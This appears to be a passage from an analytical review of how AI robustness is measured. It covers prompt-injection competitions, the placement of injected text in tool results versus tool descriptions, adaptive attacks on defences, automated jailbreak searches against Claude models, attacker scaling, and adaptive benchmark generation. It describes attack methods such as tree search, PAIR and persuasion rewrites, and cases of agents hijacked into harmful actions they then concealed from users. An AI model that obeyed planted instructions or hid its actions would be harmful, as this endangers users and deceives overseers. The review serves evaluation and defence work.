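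An average over tasks also mixes harms of very different severity. One of the five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger, while another was copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that running a malicious script was among the more successful tasks, and also among the more dangerous because an attacker can do almost anything afterwards.

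Comparisons between versions also depend on the number of tries. Suppose an update reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 5% per try, so that the new model looks ten times as robust on a single try. Over 25 tries, the attack will almost certainly succeed at least once on the old model and has a 72% chance of doing so on the new one. Both comparisons are correct, but an evaluator who tested the old model with one try and the new one with 25 would report that the update had made the model less robust.

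### A public competition with 13 models

A red team of government staff is small, and its members may all think of similar attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that opened the search for attacks to the public, with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with partners including CAISI, the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

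Dziemian and colleagues wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for agents that write code, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each one, participants saw the conversation so far and the action they had to trick the agent into taking. They could write text in one place, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The website hid the models' names so that participants could not choose a target by reputation.

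For most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply concealed it from the user. The second condition lowers the rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%, the highest of all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its overall rate.

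The rates are also lower because they count every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, though participants could try a text as often as they liked before asking for a judgement. They submitted 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate is 12.8% of submitted attempts, but 3.2% of all attempts. Both figures measure success per attempt, not the share of scenarios in which a model can be hijacked. In the main part of the competition, participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

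Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end. In Dziemian (2026), *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the organiser concludes from this that more effort always produced more successful attacks. That seems right for the scenarios as a whole, but the count includes many variations on the same idea. One participant wrote 63 very similar attacks from a single template, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A frozen collection of successful attacks may therefore cover far fewer distinct weaknesses than it has items.

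### Which of the attacks worked on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, as a fixed test set. They recorded the source model of each attack and ran each one once on all 13 models, but left out the computer-use attacks for models that can't read images.

| Source model | Attacks | Success on other models |
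|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks found on robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but they seldom transferred in the other direction. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. The single pair of models in the study of refusal directions was consistent with this asymmetry, but image classifiers showed the reverse, so it does not hold for robust source models in general.

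The figures for Opus 4.5 deserve some caution because they rest on 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Those attacks also come from the few scenarios in which anyone hijacked Opus, and every model may be easy to hijack in those scenarios. Participants could also reuse on one model a text that had worked on another. If they mainly tried texts on Opus that had already succeeded elsewhere, the attacks that broke it would work on many models because of how participants found them. A fair test of the explanation would compare attacks from different source models within the same scenarios.

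Some of the attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the source model. When the source was a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. This is the selection effect from the opening example of a model that fails at random, so a transfer rate of 50% may be about as high as the repeat success rate on the source model.

Every total computed from this set depends on which models the attacks came from. Seven of the more vulnerable models account for 70% of the attacks, and Opus 4.5 accounts for 1.6%. The attacks succeeded against Opus 2.5% of the time overall, or about 67 times. At least 22 of those successes came from the 44 attacks found on Opus itself, so the 2,635 attacks found on other models succeeded at most 1.7% of the time. A new model as robust as Opus would get an excellent score on this set, even though the competition had already produced successful attacks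 on Opus in a third of the scenarios. For a later release, those 44 attacks are probably a more demanding test than the other 2,635.

Dziemian and colleagues also ran the set on Gemini 3 Pro, a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro that was not included in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% on its predecessor. The comparison favours the new model because 344 of the attacks were included only for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this can't account for the whole difference. Even if all 344 worked again on the old model and none worked on the new one, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded at least 36% of the time on the old model and at most 19% on the new one. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these attacks better, but nobody had yet searched for attacks on it, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also seemed resistant before anyone searched for attacks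 on that model.

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, as Dynabench's organisers tried to do for language tasks. It has published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models, and gives each developer the attacks on its own models. Sharing these attacks helps developers fix weaknesses, but a developer's next model may then have been trained on part of the test.

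### Moving the same text to another place

A frozen attack fixes where the text appears as well as its wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical planted texts either in a tool's output, the usual place, or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. An attacker can control the description if the agent uses tools supplied by strangers. They tested 13 models in all four AgentDojo environments and changed only where the text appeared.

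Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the instructions in tool results and 74.6% of those in tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between tool results and tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one route is a very weak guide to its rank on the other.

The effect varied widely between models, which the average does not show. For the typical model, testing only tool results understated the higher of the two success rates by 1.4 points, but for Gemini 3 Flash it did so by 65.8. Sakib and colleagues predicted which route would be worse for a model in one environment from its results in the other three, and were right 76.9% of the time. An evaluator with a small budget could use such predictions to choose which route to search first. The predictions might not hold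 after an update, because training a model to resist attacks in tool results could leave it just as vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions. An evaluator who reran only the usual test, on tool results, would then report the improvement and miss the remaining weakness.

### Frozen and re-optimised attacks on defences

Developers also protect agents by adding defences to or around a model, such as extra training to ignore planted instructions or filters that look for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' usual tests can't show that these defences work, because they use either a fixed list of attacks or a weak search that wasn't designed for the defence being tested. The paper calls for tests that are re-optimised against each defence with a large search budget.

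They retested twelve recent defences on this principle. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one of the twelve, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and attacks found by a new search succeeded 96% of the time. Athalye and colleagues had done very similar work on image defences seven years earlier, with much the same outcome.

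These results concern defences rather than new versions of a model, but an evaluator faces the same problem with both because the old attacks predate the defence or model being tested. The results can't show how large the gap typically is, because Nasr and colleagues tailored their effort to breaking each defence.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used AgentDojo's fixed attacks and six automated searches that revise the planted text after seeing what the agent does. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful re-optimised one. On Qwen, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for re-optimised ones, a gap of 20.1 points. The gap on Llama was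 11.5 points, and the average for the two models was 15.8.

The two rates come from different sets of cases, however. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but the searches were too resource-intensive to run on all of them. They ran the searches on 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, and any attack would tend to do better on such a subset. Suppose the fixed attacks defeat a defence in 91 of the 420 cases (21.7%). If 17 of those 91 were among the chosen 40, the fixed attacks would already score 42.5% on the subset, and the search would have added nothing. He and colleagues could easily have settled this by reporting the fixed attacks' score on the same 40 cases. Without that score, 15.8 points is not a reliable estimate of what re-optimising adds.

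Some of the individual results are harder to explain by the choice of cases. Several defences with low rates under fixed attacks reached up to 50% under search, which is 20 of the 40 cases. If the fixed attacks had defeated a defence that reached 50% in fewer than 20 of the 420 cases (4.8%), the choice of cases could not by itself produce the higher rate. The re-optimised rates may also be too low, because all six searches were automated. On the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search, the humans together succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

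He and colleagues also show how training on the results of a search can mislead a developer. They trained Qwen on attacks from one automated search, which had converged on two templates. The model then resisted attacks like those in its training, but its failure rate on an unseen type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A developer who reported only the first result would have claimed an improvement. The paper's own defence rewards the search for finding varied attacks and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. In the six searches, every attack succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. So far, this evidence comes from the developers' own test, as did the original evidence for the twelve retested defences.

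### Whether a determined search overstates the risk

An evaluator who keeps searching until something works will nearly always find a failure, and may then make a model sound more dangerous than it is in use. The competition gave participants advantages that real attackers seldom have. They saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and got immediate feedback. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Wrong details can make an attack less likely to work, and messages with the wrong name succeeded half as often. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

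The test's success rate per attempt should be an upper bound for real attackers who know less, but its list of scenarios in which a model can be hijacked is only a lower bound, because any search can miss some.

The risk implied by a success rate per attempt also depends on how often agents encounter attacks. In his summary of the competition, Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk for agents that process thousands of outside texts a day, but hardly any of those texts contain an attack. If an agent reads 5,000 texts a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack as good as the average one in the competition, a success rate of 0.5% means one hijacking every 400 days. A company running 1,000 such agents would have two or three a day. The number of texts, frequency of attacks and number of agents in this example are invented. None of these tests measures the real frequency of attacks,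 which matters most.

The objection therefore applies to presenting 81% as the chance that a Claude user will be hijacked. It is a much weaker reason for relying on the frozen attacks, because their 11% doesn't estimate that chance either. Anyone can buy access to the same commercial model, build a similar agent, and work on a text in private until it succeeds, then send it to thousands of people. CAISI's red team did roughly this when it developed attacks in one environment that worked in three others. Its search was also limited, since a team from two institutes carried it out as a single exercise.

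Filters and restrictions around the model may reduce the risk, but they need the same kind of test, since several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were filters. A restriction on what the agent can do may be more dependable than a filter that has to recognise an attack. In the original AgentDojo experiments, having GPT-4o choose its tools before it read any outside text, and blocking the rest, reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. This protection is limited because in 17% of cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

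## Three Claude releases compared with automated search

CAISI searched for new attacks on only one Claude release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran automated searches on three: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tests whether a user can get harmful help that the models should refuse. Franco applied two methods to all three models, and these methods succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest model.

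Only the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is an ordinary update. Opus is a separate line of models, and Fable has additional classifiers that block requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The study does not cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Four kinds of attack and five judges

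Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as cybersecurity and economic crime. An open model that no longer refuses such requests served as the attacker, rewriting each request with access only to Claude's text responses.

Two of the methods, TAP and PAIR, are the searches Liu and colleagues used on GPT, Llama and Qwen. In TAP, a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the ones that draw the most promising replies, and rewrites those for up to three rounds. In PAIR, the attacker revises a prompt after each refusal, for up to twelve rounds. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once, using a technique of human persuasion, without feedback. The last method disguises the request with six fixed templates and involves no search.

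A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five judge models, each from a different company, then assessed every flagged reply, and Franco counted a success only if at least four classified the reply as harmful. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
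| Average of these two | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| PAIR, some of the requests | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

The templates almost never worked in 46,956 attempts on each of the two models tested with them. On Opus 4.8, they broke at most 1.0% of the requests, counting each success as a different request, while tree search broke 8.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to the templates, because a whole search counts as one attempt even though it sends many prompts. Testing with only the templates would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

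The PAIR results are not comparable across models. A software fault stopped the Fable 5 run after 27 of the 55 request subcategories, the Opus 4.8 run covered 38, and Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost.

Fable 5.1 ranks last on the average of the two complete methods only because of persuasion. Under tree search, it and Opus 4.8 differ by 18 successes in 7,826, well within sampling error. The share of requests that at least one method broke would be closer to the worst-case error than this average. The published totals only give a range for that share: 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5, 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is clearly the best on this measure, but the ranges for the other two overlap.

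From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5% on child-safety requests but rose from 2.9% to 11.3% on criminal and economic requests. On cybersecurity requests, the attack success rate was much higher against Opus 4.8 (11.4%) than against Fable 5 (0.6%) or Fable 5.1 (1.1%).

### When the model returns nothing

Franco also recorded how often each model returned any text at all. Opus 4.8 did so in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. A blank reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing gets a lower success rate:

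$$\text{success rate} = \text{share answered} \times \text{success rate among answered attempts}$$

The study gives the success rates among answered attempts, and dividing the overall rates by them gives the share answered under each method.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search, success among answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
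| Persuasion, answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion, success among answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the tree-search success rate rose by a factor of 1.74. The newer model answered 1.41 times as often, and the attempts it answered succeeded 1.24 times as often, so more than half of the increase comes from answering more. But the success rate for persuasion rose 18-fold, and the higher answer rate explains only a factor of 1.3.

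The blank replies, which Franco treats as refusals, more probably came from Fable's classifiers, because the study counts an attempt as answered when the model declines in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, says that its classifiers block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, which fits the higher answer rate. If the classifiers did produce the blank replies, much of the apparent decline under tree search comes from their blocking fewer requests.

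Whether to correct for blank replies depends on what is being measured. A blocked reply does no harm, so the overall success rate is the right measure of how often the product gives harmful help. The success rate among answered attempts comes closer to describing the model behind the filter, but it is imperfect because the filter changes which requests the model answers.

Suppose a model would give harmful help on 10 of 40 obviously dangerous requests and on 6 of 60 milder ones. Without a filter, it gives harmful help on 16% of the requests it answers. If a filter blocks the 40 dangerous requests, the same model's rate falls to 10%. Such filtering may partly explain Fable 5's low figures. Franco describes the persuasion result as a difference among prompts that all three models answered, but each model's percentage is calculated from the attempts that model answered. Comparing the models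 only on requests that all three answered would remove much of this problem.

### How many judges have to agree

Four of the judges classified between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies as harmful, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash classified only 20% that way. Franco kept every vote, so the table can show how the combined success rate for tree search and persuasion, in per cent, changes with the number of votes a success needs.

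| Model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 9.91 | 8.68 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 4.13 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 9.75 | 9.35 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the least robust if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the least robust if three or more are required.

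Requiring a fifth vote divides Opus 4.8's rate by 4.2, Fable 5's by 3.3 and Fable 5.1's by 2.0. These figures don't support Franco's argument that using the same judges for every model leaves the gaps between models intact, and that a fifth vote lowers all three rates by a similar factor. The models fail on different kinds of request, and a judge may be stricter about some kinds than others. Requiring all five votes largely means requiring Gemini's, so the last column may depend heavily on what Gemini classifies as harmful.

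Measured success rates depend on the judging panel. The first edition of Franco's study, from June 2026, used three judges and required two votes, which gave tree-search success rates of 11.51% for Opus 4.8 and 6.10% for Fable 5. With the new panel, the rates for the same models were 8.52% and 5.02%. One of the original judges had confirmed at least 99% of the cases it reviewed, so almost every case needed only one more vote. Both the judges and the model changed between the old 6.10% for Fable 5 and the new 8.75% for Fable 5.1, so those two rates aren't directly comparable.

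Nobody has checked a large number of the verdicts by hand. Franco read a small sample and found that about a fifth of the confirmed replies began like refusals but then provided the help. Judging replies only by their openings would therefore miss many successes.

### Why the attacker matters

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3 32B. Some months later, Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a version of Qwen3.8 27B, because the older attacker was no longer the strongest available. Any difference between the results for the two Fable releases could therefore reflect the change of attacker as well as the change of Claude model.

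Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the choice of attacker matters. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 target models, testing over 600 pairs. The attacks were TAP, PAIR, one-shot persuasion and a fourth method that works through a longer conversation. For each pair, they recorded the best success rate any method achieved on 50 harmful requests.

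They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to measure general capability. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Attackers' success against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and fell rapidly once the target was more capable.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a *capability gap*. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions, then

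$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The gap is zero for equal scores and negative if the target is more capable. If s is the success rate, their median curve is

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The next table applies this curve to invented scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
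| 80% | 60% | 71% |

If an evaluator keeps the attacker at 60% while the developer moves from a model at 60% to one at 80%, the success rate falls from 31% to 8%. But people who want to misuse the new model can use newer attackers too, and if the attacker has improved as much as the target, the success rate is still 31%. A fixed attacker therefore has some of the same weakness as a frozen test set, even though it writes new prompts for every model. Changing only the attacker raises the success rate on the old model from 31% to 71%.

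For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. *Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can now improve the attack algorithms themselves.

Capability alone doesn't determine robustness. Four early Llama models resisted far more capable attackers, while later Llama releases followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the early models' resistance came from unusually intensive safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. A new release can therefore be more capable but less robust than an earlier one.

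### How much the new attacker could explain

Franco accepts that the size of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is uncertain, but defends its direction. Franco argues partly that a stronger attacker should help about equally under both methods, whereas the gap is large under persuasion and "exactly zero" under tree search among answered attempts. But the study's table gives 9.74% and 12.07% for tree search, not equal rates. The gap of 2.3 percentage points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

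The assumption of equal help is also doubtful, because a search can make up for a weak attacker by trying more prompts. If a weak attacker's prompt works 20% of the time on any given request and a strong attacker's works 60% of the time, the strong attacker is three times as successful with one prompt each. With twelve independent prompts each, the weak attacker succeeds on 93% of the requests and the strong one on nearly all of them.

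Franco also points to the fall in successful child-safety attacks, which a stronger attacker would not cause. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 or its filters improved on those requests, but it doesn't show how much the new attacker affected results in other categories. The two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same family, which is weak reassurance because models of the same size can differ a lot between generations.

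Panfilov and colleagues' curve gives a rough idea of how much better the new attacker would have to be. If the old attacker scored 65% on MMLU-Pro, one that scored about 72% would raise tree-search success on an unchanged model from 5.02% to 8.75%. An attacker would need to score about 91% to raise persuasion success from 0.42% to 7.63%. These figures are rough because the starting score is invented and the curve comes from older models and the best of four methods. They suggest that the new attacker could explain the whole tree-search gap but probably not the whole persuasion gap.

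Anthropic's own tests, which did not involve Franco's attackers, are some evidence of a real decline. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the difference remains. Franco acknowledges this but has not run that test.

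The tree search on Fable 5.1 also used a different scorer, the attacker itself. Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of scorer hardly affected success when they judged every reply afterwards. Franco's judges saw only the replies that the scorer had flagged, so they could not count any success it missed. They confirmed 94% of the flagged replies in this search, compared with 54% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases, which would make the reported success rate for Fable 5.1 too low.

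### The same tests in successive system cards

A developer can avoid some of these problems by running one attacker on several of its models at the same time. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports such a test, using Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, the company behind the public hijacking competition. Shade tries to hijack the model 200 times in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. The card also gives results for a stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

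The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Thinking was enabled, meaning that the model reasons before it answers, and Anthropic's extra detectors for planted instructions were not used.

| Model | Earlier Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 |

Opus 5 looks more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. Switching to the stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% on the same scenarios, a larger increase than the one from 11% to 81% in CAISI's test.

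The results in the Fable rows come mostly from Opus 4.8, which can answer when Fable's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and none of those attacks succeeded.

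Many of Anthropic's products also run its detectors for planted instructions, which reduced Fable 5.1's rate in the stronger attacker's test to 12.80%. All the failures counted in the 56.87% came from Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 almost entirely to these fallbacks, so a change in the classifier alone could change the result substantially. Fable 5.1 had no failures when it answered directly, but this doesn't prove that it is immune, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

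The same substitution probably did not affect Franco's results. If Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked cybersecurity requests, the success rate on the Fable models should have been much closer to Opus 4.8's 11.4%.

Gray Swan also has a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, which grew out of competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues organised. The September edition contains 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, to avoid the bias against source models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 6.5% chance of success on Fable 5, 4.8% on Opus 5 and 1.0% on Fable 5.1.

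In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 from Anthropic's July card, for the same number of attempts. The September card added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and included the fallbacks, and Opus 5's figure more than doubled without a new release. In the September edition, where both models faced the same attacks, Fable 5.1's figure of 1.0% was almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing that 1.0% with the July figure would suggest that the risk had only halved.

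The July results also cover several OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 20.8%, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, had 20.0%. The update therefore made almost no difference on these attacks. The other versions of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol.

Older figures are even less comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The attacks and the maximum number of attempts have since changed.

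In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with looser safeguards, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5 took first place in July, and in September Fable 5.1 became Anthropic's best model on the benchmark. The models may really be improving at that pace, or Anthropic may have trained them on competition attacks that Gray Swan shared with it.

Anthropic's browser tests changed as well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in July. The September card uses 110 scenarios with attacks first found on Opus 4.7. These attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.09% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. They succeeded against Fable 5.1 29 times without safeguards. Of those successes, 21 came after a fallback to an Opus model, although fallbacks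 made up 16% of attempts.

A settings mistake also affected earlier cards. Gray Swan discovered that its runs on Claude 5 models "without thinking" had left thinking enabled. With the correct settings, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded on Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts with thinking and 40.30% without.

Doing well against planted instructions doesn't mean a model will refuse harmful requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1's, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison.

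Some cards don't give the figures needed for such comparisons. VentureBeat reports that when the company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in longer conversations, and that OpenAI's card contains no equivalent measurements.

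## Automatic search for hard questions and coding problems

A model searching for harmful replies, like the attacker models run against Claude, only has to recognise a harmful reply, but one searching for hard questions in history or programming also needs the right answers. If it can work them out unaided, other models of similar ability probably can too, so the questions won't be hard for them.

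### AutoBencher: a search over topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) got round this by giving the question writer material that the tested models did not have. GPT-4 wrote questions on history, economics and science from Wikipedia articles, and the tested models answered without them. For mathematics, GPT-4 wrote a short program with each question and took the program's output as the answer, while the tested models could not run code. For other languages, GPT-4 wrote the questions in English and a translation system translated them. When GPT-4 wrote the economics questions without the articles, the two strongest models answered every question correctly.

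The search looks for hard topics instead of hard individual questions. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics, such as "important events in World War II". The program drops obscure topics, which for most subjects are those whose Wikipedia pages have fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 then writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, and the model being tested answers them. Before each new round, the program gives GPT-4 the tested model's accuracy on every earlier topic.

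After the last round, the program runs all the models on every topic and picks the topic c with the highest score on

$$J(c) = \text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separation}$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. To measure novelty, the program predicts each model's accuracy from its results on existing tests, ranks the models by predicted and by actual accuracy, and subtracts the correlation between the two rankings from 1.

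For example, if three models score 70%, 60% and 50%, difficulty is 0.3 and separation is 0.067, which counts as 0.67 after weighting. If results on older tests predicted the same order, novelty is 0 and the total is 0.97. If they predicted the reverse order, the correlation is −1, novelty is 2 and the total is 2.97. Chance can also raise novelty, since models of similar ability easily swap places on 50 questions. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 300 to 500 questions on the topic with the highest total. A run cost about $15.

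The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results do not describe current models. The table compares AutoBencher's questions with MMLU, a human-written multiple-choice exam, and with questions that paid workers wrote on the topics AutoBencher found. The first three columns give the best model's error rate in per cent, and the last three give the rank of Google's Gemini Pro among 17 models.

| Subject | Error, MMLU | Error, AutoBencher | Error, workers' questions | Gemini rank, MMLU | Gemini rank, AutoBencher | Gemini rank, workers' questions |
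|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3 | 44.0 | 26.9 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Economics | 5.6 | 32.1 | 13.0 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Science | 40.0 | 47.5 | 26.8 | 7 | 14 | 5 |

Li and colleagues report 22% more errors than on existing tests, which is roughly the average rise over these three subjects. Their results contradict their claim that the improvement held in every domain. In the multilingual test, the best model's error rate was 61% on the existing questions and 11% on AutoBencher's. In mathematics, the new questions were harder but separated the models less well.

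Li and colleagues asked people to write questions on the same topics, to check that the topics themselves were hard and not just GPT-4's questions about them. They conclude that the same trends appeared, but their table only partly supports this. The human-written questions were much easier than GPT-4's and, in science, easier than MMLU. Li and colleagues had reported that Gemini Pro had gaps in its knowledge of the economics topic, Fordism (Henry Ford's system of mass production), and the science topic, the Permian extinction. The gap on Fordism also appeared on the human-written questions, but on the Permian extinction Gemini Pro came fifth, better than its usual rank. The ranks are imprecise because people wrote only about 50 questions per topic, but the supposed gap on the Permian extinction may have been a weakness on the kind of question GPT-4 wrote. One of those asked how far a carbon-isotope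 ratio falls below normal, a detail that someone who understands the extinction well could easily miss.

Human checkers found wrong answers in about 5% of the questions, ranging from 3% in mathematics to about 7% in history and science. They rated the economics questions about as important as MMLU's.

### Questions written from a model's own mistakes

AutoBencher gives the question writer only a model's results on each topic. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) also gives the writer the target model's answers and reasoning. The target first takes an ordinary test. An evaluator model then reads a sample of its right and wrong answers, proposes a possible weakness, such as contract clauses with several exceptions, and writes a new question to test for it. If the target answers correctly, the evaluator revises the proposed weakness.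 This is a re-optimised test because the evaluator repeats the process for each new target.

The evaluator produced significantly harder questions when its input showed which answers were wrong. Including the target's reasoning also made legal questions harder, but not questions about common misconceptions.

Another model checks whether each question is correct, difficult and on topic, and rejects between 40% and 70% of them. A similarity filter removes a further 20% to 50%. Without this filter, many similar questions about one weakness could be counted as separate failures.

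For forecasting, Brown and colleagues avoided the need for a correct answer by checking whether a model's forecasts agree with one another. Suppose a model gives an early election a probability of a = 0.6, and gives the governing party a probability of b = 0.5 of winning if there is one. The probability of an early election that the governing party wins must then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the model answers c = 0.2 when asked directly, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong, and the evaluator knows this before any election takes place. Brown and colleagues scored the inconsistency as

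$$v = \frac{|ab-c|}{\sqrt{ab\,\big(a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big)+c(1-c)+\beta}}$$

where β is a small constant. The denominator gives a gap more weight when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Leaving out β, the example scores 0.18.

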